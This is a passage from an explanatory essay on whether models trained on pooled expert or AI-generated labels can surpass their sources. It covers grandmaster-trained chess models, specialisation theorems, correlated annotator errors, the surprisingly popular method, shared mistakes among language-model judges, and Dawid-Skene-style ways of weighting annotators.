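Frisoni and colleagues used games by much better players. They collected about 1,200 to 11,000 games from each of ten leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The average rating was 2,817. They started from Karvonen's larger chess model, which has 50 million parameters and was trained on Lichess games with no cap on players' ratings. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each grandmaster's moves and another on the pooled games of all ten.

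They also built a routed model from the copies for five of the strongest players. At each layer, a small trained network called a router selects two of the five copies based on the game so far, and the model blends their outputs. The routed model scored higher than the pooled one at every Stockfish level from 0 to 5. This comparison doesn't show whether pooling the games was better or worse than learning from a single grandmaster.

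The experiment also can't isolate the effect of routing from that of pooling, because the routed model has about 185 million parameters, against 51 million for an ordinary copy, and draws on five selected players instead of all ten. A better control is a set of routed models of the same size whose copies learned from random portions of the pooled games. The model with one copy per grandmaster beat these too, so keeping each player's games together seems to have helped.

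The next table gives scores against Stockfish level 0, with a draw counting as half a win. In the first column of scores, the program loses the game if it makes an illegal move, while in the second it can choose only legal moves.

| Model | Illegal moves lose | Only legal moves allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Giri | 63.7 | 79.0 |
| Nakamura | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| Nepomniachtchi | 65.3 | 76.8 |
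| So | 65.6 | 76.4 |
| Routed combination of all five | 69.7 | 78.1 |

When an illegal move loses the game, the routed model beats the best single-player model by 4.1 points. If each score comes from about 1,000 games, that lead is a little over two standard errors. When only legal moves are allowed, the Giri model scores 0.9 points higher than the routed model, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the routed model's advantage therefore seems to come from making fewer illegal moves rather than choosing better legal moves. This weakens the case that it combines the grandmasters' different strengths.

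None of these models plays nearly as well as the people it imitates. Stockfish's level 0 has an official estimated rating of about 1320, so a score of 69.7% against it suggests a rating of roughly 1465, more than 1,300 points below the grandmasters' average. Frisoni and colleagues warn against comparing such figures with ratings from elsewhere, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Grandmasters choose moves after calculating many turns ahead, and a small model trained only on the moves probably cannot reproduce that calculation.

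This makes it more plausible that a limit in the model kept ChessFormer 1500 from playing better, since even training on grandmasters' games didn't get a model of the same size far beyond amateur play. But 1500 is not a hard limit for such models. Frisoni and colleagues also fine-tuned the three ChessFormers. Scores rose slightly with the rating cap and were much higher when they started from Karvonen's model instead. Models of this size can therefore benefit from different training data, and a lack of knowledge among players rated below 1500 may also explain part of the result.

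### What the results imply about exceeding human ability

Zhang and colleagues say their paper shows only the removal of errors and offers no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning", though they expected that people worried about superintelligence might cite it as evidence of a threat. They also note that their theory assumes the same conditions in testing as in training, so it would have to change to cover reasoning or new combinations of skills.

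*When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a newsletter essay from Programmable Mutter, treats generative models as a way of organising human knowledge, not as individual minds, and reads the chess result as support for that view. On this account, the model beats mediocre players because it finds the move that most of them would choose. This mechanism fits the evidence well. The essay also concludes that the chess paper suggests such performance is not a sign of general intelligence, but that conclusion needs care because an experiment that shows one way to beat the contributors doesn't rule out others.

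The essay also states that the effect disappears when the model learns from very good players. The chess study didn't test this, because its highest cap was 1500, an ordinary amateur rating. The grandmaster models learned from very good players and fell far short of them, but that is probably stronger evidence of the models' limits than of whether strong players' errors cancel out.

In the comments on Programmable Mutter, one reader calls the paper's title misleading and points out that chess is a very small world. The same reader asks what happens when the common view is wrong, which seems the more serious objection. In chess, an engine can expose mistakes that most players share, but many other subjects have no comparable way to find them.

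Cunningham's highest standard takes the best human on each question. The model trained on 100 error-prone sources easily beats each of them but falls short of this standard, because at least one of the 100 almost certainly has any given fact right. A model that does better on the two-step questions than shortcuts allow meets the standard, because no single expert knows the answers, though two experts who talked to each other could answer any of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* leaves out what it calls skill discovery, which would presumably mean learning to do something that the sources could not do even together.

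Chess programs have gone far beyond human play by methods other than imitating people. Frisoni and colleagues recount that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. They also describe transformers with up to 270 million parameters that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. These programs learned from the results of games or from an engine's calculations, so their training didn't depend on most people choosing the best move.

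## What changes when experts specialise or share the same mistakes?

A model trained on experts' pooled labels can beat all of them, even when it samples at temperature 1, if they mostly label the questions they answer well, but it can do worse than any of them if they mostly label the ones they answer badly. Shared mistakes limit how much averaging or voting can help. When experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 100 estimates is about as good as averaging three independent ones. Adding votes doesn't correct a mistake that most experts make.

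### When experts label what they know

The earlier result for temperature 1 assumed that each expert's share of the labels is the same on every input. When experts specialise, the source weight g(i|x) changes with the input.

With two experts, a and b, the weights g(a|x) and g(b|x) sum to 1. The model's expected reward on input x therefore differs from expert a's by

$$r_x(\bar f) - r_x(f_a) = g(b|x)\,\big[r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a)\big]$$

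because the model departs from a only when it copies b. The same holds with a and b exchanged. Averaging over the test inputs, the model beats both experts exactly when two inequalities hold:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(b|x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[g(a|x)\,(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\big] > 0$$

Adding them gives Theorem 2.1 of *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

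On balance, the expert who supplies more of the labels on an input has to be the one who answers it better. The theorem gives a necessary condition, since two positive numbers have a positive sum, but not a sufficient one, since the sum can also be positive when one of them is negative.

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer answer yes/no questions, half of them about medicine and half about law. Each is right 90% of the time on their own topic and 30% on the other, so each scores 60% overall. If each supplies 80% of the labels on their own topic, the model is right 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If each supplies only 20% of the labels on their own topic, the model is right 42% of the time.

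| Specialist's share of their topic's labels | Sampling at temperature 1 | Most likely answer, random errors | Most likely answer, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 40% | 54% | 100% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% | 0% | 30% |

At temperature 1, the model beats both experts whenever the specialists supply more than half of their topic's labels. Near temperature 0, a third is enough if errors are random, because the right answer then has more than half the labels. In the 40% row, the condition in Theorem 2.1 doesn't hold, but the low-temperature model still scores 100%. The condition is necessary only at temperature 1, because the theorem's proof is based on the scores of sampled answers.

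The condition in Theorem 2.1 is not sufficient. If the 80% shares stay the same but medicine makes up 90% of the test questions, the doctor scores 84% and the model still scores 78%. The theorem's condition holds easily, since the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on every question. But the first of the two exact inequalities fails, with a value of −0.06, which is the model's score minus the doctor's. The model outscores both experts only if medicine and law each make up less than 80% of the test.

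A version for any number of experts separates the effect of specialisation from the average. Writing ḡ_i for expert i's mean weight over the test inputs,

$$R(\bar f) = \sum_i \bar g_i\,R(f_i) + \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(i|x),\, r_x(f_i)\big)$$

The first sum is the weighted average reward from the earlier sections. The second is positive if experts tend to have more weight where they do well. In the original example, each expert's covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and together the covariances raise the average from 60% to 78%. When the specialists supply only 20% of their topics' labels, the covariances are negative and the average falls to 42%.

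An expert can label mostly questions on their own topic and still supply a minority of that topic's labels. Suppose the doctor and the lawyer each devote 80% of their labels to their own topic, but the lawyer contributes nine times as many labels in total. The doctor then supplies only 31% of the medical labels, and the model is right on 48% of medical questions and 88% of legal ones. Its overall score of 68% is still higher than either expert's, but the doctor is much more accurate than the model on medical questions.

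### How far experts keep to what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests specialisation in the fictional world described earlier. The researchers divided its facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert a different accuracy, s, on each cluster. Overall, each expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version of the experiment and 10% in the other. When a fact came up, the expert wrote it down with probability

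$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

At α = 1, experts never write about clusters they know nothing about. At α = 0.8, they still write false versions of a fifth of the facts that come up from such clusters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on a million paragraphs for each setting, with α between 0.8 and 1. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge.

Some of this follows from the set-up. If each expert knows 1% of the clusters perfectly and nothing about the rest, the data at α = 1 contain no false statements, so a model only has to memorise them. Slightly lower values of α are a much harder test. At α = 0.95, roughly 17% of the statements about a typical fact are true, and at 0.8 only about 5% are. A model can still find the truth by giving its most likely answer, provided the false statements name many different people and places.

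The paper presents specialisation as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But the experts' false beliefs appear to be separate random substitutions, as in the experiment without specialists, so the results don't show how well specialisation works against shared misconceptions. If all the non-experts believed the same false version, it would outnumber the truth by about 20 to 1 at α = 0.8. The truth would be more common only if non-experts stayed almost completely silent, with α above about 0.99, or above about 0.89 if each expert knew 10% of the clusters.

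### Topics where the least accurate talk most

People often write about what they know, so Cunningham expects a language model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. This works if the people who talk most about a topic also know the most about it. He suggests that the reverse may hold for conspiracy theories, partisan political issues and pseudoscience, where a model would then do worse than the average person.

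His example is from October 2023, when GPT-4 answered a question about the characteristics of Virgos by listing their traits as if they were facts. Most people who write at length about Virgos believe in astrology, and sceptics have little reason to discuss it. The example is ambiguous, since the answer may accurately describe what astrologers believe, which could be what the user wanted.

This is the case in which specialists supply 20% of their topic's labels, and the table above shows that a low temperature makes it worse. A developer can change the weights by adding labels from chosen people. Cunningham notes that fine-tuning on answers written by paid raters improves most benchmark scores, but he thinks it could also make the model lose some specialist knowledge, because the raters are not experts. The added answers may dilute the labels from both the astrologers and the hydrologists.

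### How many independent experts is a group worth?

Even when every expert labels every input, their mistakes may coincide. The effect is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates, such as the width of a nodule, where a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average. Suppose k experts make errors with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation c. A correlation of 1 means that they always err by the same amount in the same direction, and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average error is

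$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e_i\Big) = \frac{1}{k^2}\big[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,c\,\sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the k individual variances and the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different experts. An average of n independent experts would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent experts:

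$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,c}$$

With c = 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, a hundred to 3.26 and a thousand to 3.33. The effective number never exceeds 1/c, because a variance of cσ² remains however many experts are added. A hundred experts with correlation 0.3 reduce the typical error by only 45%, compared with 90% if they were independent.

The correlation describes errors across many questions, and experts' errors can be correlated even if the experts don't influence each other on any question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show this with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities one can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, and split each error into the model's average error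 on that question and a remainder that varies from answer to answer. The remainders were almost uncorrelated, but the average errors on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance for the median model.

By the formula, 30 answers from one such model count as 1.10 independent answers, and 30 answers from 30 different models would count as 1.65. In the experiment, averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its typical error by a median of 1.7%. Independent answers with no bias on any question would have reduced it by 74–79%.

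Most of the error was fixed rather than random. Letting the copies debate for three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so the copies agreed much more but were no more accurate. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the question-specific error.

### Why a common misconception survives any vote

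The jury theorem implies that if 70% of annotators believe a false answer to a yes/no question, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The correlation between annotators' errors doesn't show how often this happens. In both cases below, each annotator is right 80% of the time and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3.

- Everyone is always right on 54.5% of the questions. On the rest, each annotator has a 56% chance of being right. A large enough group gets every question right by majority vote.
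- On 88.2% of the questions, each annotator has an 88% chance of being right. On the rest, a misconception leaves each with only a 20% chance. A large group gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so its vote is right 88.2% of the time.

The correlation comes from shared difficulty in the first case and partly from a shared false belief in the second. The effective number is therefore exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to the accuracy of a vote.

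Changing the voting rule does not help if the rule uses only the answers to that one question, because a 70% majority for a true answer produces the same split of labels as a 70% majority for a false one. Telling them apart requires other information, such as who has been reliable on other questions or what the annotators expect each other to say.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use people's predictions of each other's answers. They asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, presumably because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who said no expected to be in the minority. On average, people therefore predicted a larger share of "yes" votes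 than there was, which made "no" the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that got more votes than predicted.

The argument for the method compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If 60% actually do, "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular. The right answer is always more popular in the world where it is right than in the other one, so in a large group of ideally rational people it is more popular than they predict on average.

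Prelec and colleagues prove that weighting votes by confidence would not be enough. In their model, two questions produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite answers. One asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
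| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In the model, before people consult their own evidence, they all lean towards yes for Philadelphia and towards no for Columbia. The same 67% yes vote is therefore lower than expected for Philadelphia and higher than expected for Columbia.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, but the reduction was 48% on capitals and only 14% on general knowledge. The artwork results show how a vote can amplify a shared belief. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they guess low when in doubt. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing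 it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect required only about 25% of the votes for a high price, instead of 50%.

The "surprisingly popular" method requires that some people have the relevant evidence, which is less certain for future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the method with majority voting for predicting American sports and election results.

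| Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top fifth on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, perfect scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly fans and bettors | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did slightly better among people with tested knowledge, but the gain was two to seven extra correct forecasts per study, which could easily be chance. Testing the knowledge seems to matter, since among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method scored 71.8%, against 77.3% for a majority vote.

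Ordinary training labels record what annotators answered but not what they expected others to answer, so a dataset builder has to ask for both when collecting the labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid asking about expectations for panels of language models by estimating from many other questions how often one model gives the same answer as another. They prove that, on average, this version of the method favours the right answer no more strongly than a majority vote does. They attribute this to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves less for the method to correct.

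Another reason, which seems at least as important, is that the models' predictions come from average agreement over all questions, so they contain no information about the specific question being asked. The human method works on the Philadelphia question because some people know that others get it wrong. Without that knowledge, the method always agrees with the majority when there are two possible answers and the models are equally accurate and equally correlated.

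### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models now do much of the work of human annotators, including grading benchmarks, filtering training text and supplying reward signals, so it matters whether their labels share mistakes. Using several models from different companies would help most if the models made different mistakes.

In the largest measurement, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors.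 So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Random choice is a low standard for comparison. Test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and people would presumably share many of these mistakes too. An error in the answer key would also make several correct models look wrong in the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers from their data changed the models' common error by only about 5%.

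Two comparisons suggest that models share more errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. The human figures come from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

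*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) makes the other comparison, using nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators was treated as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent votes. On three such datasets, panels of ten people counted as between 4.0 and 5.8. This comparison favours the people, since a human majority defines what counts as an error. But the nine models also counted as only 2.0 votes on a set of preference comparisons with fixed right answers.

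### What this does to panels of AI annotators

The nine AI models on Kohli's panel were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the best of them 71.8%. An ideal model trained on equal numbers of their labels would therefore score 67.5% when sampling at temperature 1. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would match the panel's majority vote, which scored 72.0%. Pooling the nine models' labels thus gains almost nothing over using the best model alone, whereas Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent models with the same accuracy would have reached about 94%.

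On the two other datasets of this kind, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Rewording the instructions or raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. That rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The same pattern appears on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models miss the same question, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

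That last figure is an upper limit for any rule that selects one of the models' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, and found that every one missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole panel fails together. A vote cannot exceed the upper limit, but a model trained on the panel's labels could in principle do so by generalising from other questions.

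Choosing models from different families, meaning different lines of development, is the obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2 + c\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities that each accepts it. If both are 10%, independent models would share an error on 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 4.2%, and with 0.26 it is 3.3%. Keeping the higher correlation but reducing both error rates to 7% would lower it further, to 2.8%.

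Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes that read truth judgments from the internal activations of 15 models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second annotator may help more than one from a different model family.

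Panels can still work well on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one model produce 12 candidate answers to each problem and used agreement among different models to choose between them. On every benchmark with room for improvement, this beat all the other selection methods tested that did not use the correct answers. On one benchmark it was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer from the model that produced the candidates. The paper attributes the gain to models whose errors are less correlated. Some of the problems came from a mathematics competition with numerical answers, where two models that are both wrong have many more ways to differ than on a multiple-choice test with one tempting wrong option. The paper also measures the gain against other ways of choosing among one model's answers, which is an easier comparison than with the best member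 of the panel.

The effects of shared errors can also go undetected if the test labels contain the same errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge and graded others against its answers, less accurate models scored higher than they deserved because their shared mistakes were marked correct. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low because they lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. If the same AI annotators labelled both the training data and the test, a model that had learned to correct their mistakes would look worse than one that repeated them.

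## How can unequal annotators be weighted without an answer key?

If annotators label the same questions and make independent errors, how often they agree is enough to work out how accurate each one is. The more accurate annotators can then be given more weight. For A, B and C, weighting them this way raises the vote's accuracy from 87.6% to 90%, the same as A's alone. But if the annotators share mistakes, the estimates can be so wrong that the weighted vote does worse than a plain majority vote. These methods also need a record of who gave each label, which pooling discards.

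### The best weights when accuracies are known

Suppose that annotators answer yes/no questions, that both answers are equally common, and that annotator i is right with probability p_i, independently of the others. Count each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, multiply it by the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and answer "yes" if the sum is positive. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

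The proof takes each pattern of votes separately. Suppose A votes "yes" while B and C vote "no". As in the earlier example with fixed errors, A alone is right on 7.2% of questions and alone is wrong on 4.8%, so "yes" is the best guess, with a 60% chance of being right. The ratio of 7.2 to 4.8 equals A's odds divided by the product of B's and C's, and taking logarithms turns this into a sum of weights. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives a similar proof.

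The weights are 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.41 for C. B and C together have only 1.79, so they never outvote A, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. But if a fourth annotator with an accuracy of 70% joins, that annotator, B and C can outvote A when all three disagree with A, and accuracy rises to 91.2%. With the right weights, an extra annotator never makes the vote worse. Even someone who is wrong on 90% of questions is as useful as A, because their weight is negative.

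A developer can also apply the weights during training by multiplying the penalty on each label by its annotator's weight. If all three annotators label every question, A has 55% of the total weight, so the model's most likely answer is always A's. Sampling at temperature 1 would score only 83.5%, because these weights are best for voting, not for sampling.

Annotators' true accuracies are rarely known, and weights based on estimates can be badly wrong. An annotator who answers all five test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, and so overrules everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For cases with very few test answers, they analyse a cautious weight equal to the estimated accuracy minus one half, which cannot make full use of one outstanding annotator. They also analyse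 a Bayesian rule, under which five correct answers out of five imply an accuracy of 6/7 and a weight of 1.79 if all accuracies are equally likely beforehand.

### Recovering accuracy from agreement

Now suppose nobody knows the right answers. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the product of two annotators' labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Let G be the right answer in the same coding. Annotator i's label times G is +1 with probability p_i and −1 otherwise, so its average is 2p_i − 1. Since G² = 1, multiplying two labels gives the same result as multiplying each by G first, and independence then gives

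$$\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j] = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

The left side needs no answer key. For the running example the values are as follows.

| Pair | Share of questions on which they agree | Expected product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

Someone who saw only the last column could still work out A's accuracy. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

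$$(2p_A-1)^2 = \frac{0.48\times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

So 2p_A − 1 is 0.8 and p_A is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds its estimator on this formula.

The square root could also be −0.8. If A, B and C were right on 10%, 20% and 40% of the questions, every product would be the same, because two people who are both usually wrong agree as often as two who are both usually right. Agreement therefore can't distinguish a set of accuracies from the set you get by subtracting each one from 100%. Bonald and Combes rule out the second set by assuming that the average of 2p_i − 1 is positive. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), Parisi, Strino and colleagues suggest assuming that most annotators do better than chance. Both assumptions are usually reasonable, but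 they fail on subjects where most people hold the same false beliefs.

If two annotators answer yes/no questions and make errors independently, 74% agreement could mean that their accuracies are 90% and 80%, or 98% and 75%, so the agreement rate alone can't determine how to weight them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that two annotators can suffice if the items fall into two groups in which "yes" is correct at different rates, for example scans that a model scores as high or low risk. Each group has three observable rates: how often each annotator says "yes" and how often both do. These six rates determine the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the true share of "yes" in each group. This works only if each annotator's error rates are the same in both groups.

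When the number of questions is limited, a weak annotator also makes it harder to estimate the others' accuracy. If A, B and C all label the same 1,000 questions, the estimate of A's accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If C were as good as B, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of questions needed grows with roughly the inverse fourth power of 2p − 1 for the annotators available for comparison, so halving 2p − 1 requires about sixteen times as many questions. In the original example, about 40 questions with known answers would measure A's accuracy as precisely as the 1,000 without.

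Larger groups contain many triples of annotators. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) combines the estimates from different triples and gives more weight to those whose members have labelled more tasks in common. A few very good triples and some bad ones are better than many average ones.

A further complication is that annotators may be better at recognising one answer than the other. On scans that are 95% normal, two readers who report a finding at random on 5% of scans would agree about 90% of the time. Parisi and colleagues therefore use the covariance, which subtracts the agreement expected from each reader's overall habits. It equals

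$$(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2)$$

where π_i is the average of annotator i's accuracy on true "yes" items and on true "no" items, and b is the difference between the shares of the two. The last factor is the same for every pair. The covariances therefore rank the annotators even if b is unknown, but they don't give the accuracies themselves.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method for more general labels comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate doctors' error rates in taking patient histories without knowing the patients' true responses. Their model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each label for each true category. It also includes each category's prevalence, or how common it is.

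If these numbers are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true category. Writing π_k for the prevalence of category k and θ_j(y|k) for the probability that annotator j gives label y when the truth is k, we have

$$P(k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(y_j|k)$$

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which the majority label is probably wrong. Category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and category 2 has 0.8. Two annotators choose category 1 and the third chooses category 2. If the truth is category 1, these labels have probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it is category 2, they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying each set together and by the category's prevalence gives 0.00975 and 0.0768, so category 1 has a probability of only 11%. It wins the vote but is unlikely to be correct because it is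 the rarer category and the third annotator seldom misses it.

An annotator who ignores the question has no effect in this model. If someone chooses category 1 nine times out of ten whatever the truth is, their label multiplies the probabilities of both categories by the same number, which cancels out. But a biased annotator can still be informative. Someone who reports far too many tumours adds a lot of information when they do report none.

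Dawid and Skene estimated the unknown numbers with expectation-maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps. The expectation step uses the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each true category for each item. The maximisation step treats those probabilities as fractional counts, so an item with an 89% chance of belonging to category 2 counts as 0.89 of a category 2 item, and recalculates the confusion matrices and prevalences. The loop usually starts from the annotators' votes, so two "yes" labels out of three give "yes" an initial probability of 2/3.

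A simplified version with one accuracy per annotator shows how the loop works on A, B and C, given unlimited questions.

| Maximisation step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77.3% | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| Second | 80.7% | 79.4% | 66.5% |
| Fifth | 85.3% | 83.2% | 60.8% |
| Eventually | 90% | 80% | 60% |

C often disagrees with the other two, so C's estimate falls quickly. The method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", takes much longer to tell A from B because it can only use their different rates of agreement with C. After five rounds, B and C together still outweigh A, so stopping there would leave the vote at 87.6%.

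Each round of the loop makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but Parisi and colleagues note that the loop can settle on a solution that is only locally best, especially if it starts from a poor majority vote. Rounding the probabilities to definite labels makes this worse. With annotators A, B and C, the majority labels would imply accuracies of 88%, 86% and 70%, and a vote weighted according to those accuracies would give the same labels, so the loop would stop after one round without improving anything.

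*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) extends the agreement approach to questions with more than two answers. It estimates the confusion matrices from how often each pair of annotators gives each pair of labels.

### Training the classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels. The images themselves are also evidence, because a scan that closely resembles many confirmed cancers is more likely to be one. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, add a classifier to the loop. The expectation step combines the annotators' labels with the classifier's current prediction, and the maximisation step retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities as well as updating the annotators' error rates. The log-odds that an item is positive are then

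$$\text{classifier's log-odds} + \text{constant} + \sum_j y_j\left[\log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}+\log\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}\right]$$

where y_j is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, α_j is annotator j's accuracy on true positives and β_j their accuracy on true negatives. This is the log-odds weight again, with a separate accuracy for each answer. Annotators need not all label the same items, since the classifier connects similar ones.

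Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, whose true labels came from biopsies. They simulated five radiologists, two skilled and three little better than chance. They scored classifiers by the probability of rating a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign region.

| Training labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Biopsy results | 0.915 |
| Joint method | 0.913 |
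| Majority vote | 0.882 |

The joint method did almost as well as training on the biopsies. In another run it scored 0.905, against 0.884 for estimating the labels first and training afterwards. But these tests favour the method, because the simulated radiologists made errors exactly as the model assumes and the researchers measured the scores on the training data. A more realistic test used four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions. On lesions held out from training, the joint method scored 0.879, majority voting 0.828 and biopsy labels 0.909. The methods ranked in the same order, but with so few lesions the size of the gain is uncertain.

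Later work replaced the simple classifier with neural networks. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) trains a network while estimating each annotator's confusion matrix. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a simpler option, which is to treat a trained classifier as another annotator that has labelled every example, and then run Dawid-Skene. This seems risky if the classifier was trained on the same annotators' labels, because it will have learned some of their mistakes and will appear to confirm them.

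### How shared mistakes mislead the estimate

All of these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. If two annotators agree because they make the same mistakes, the methods overrate both and underrate an independent annotator.

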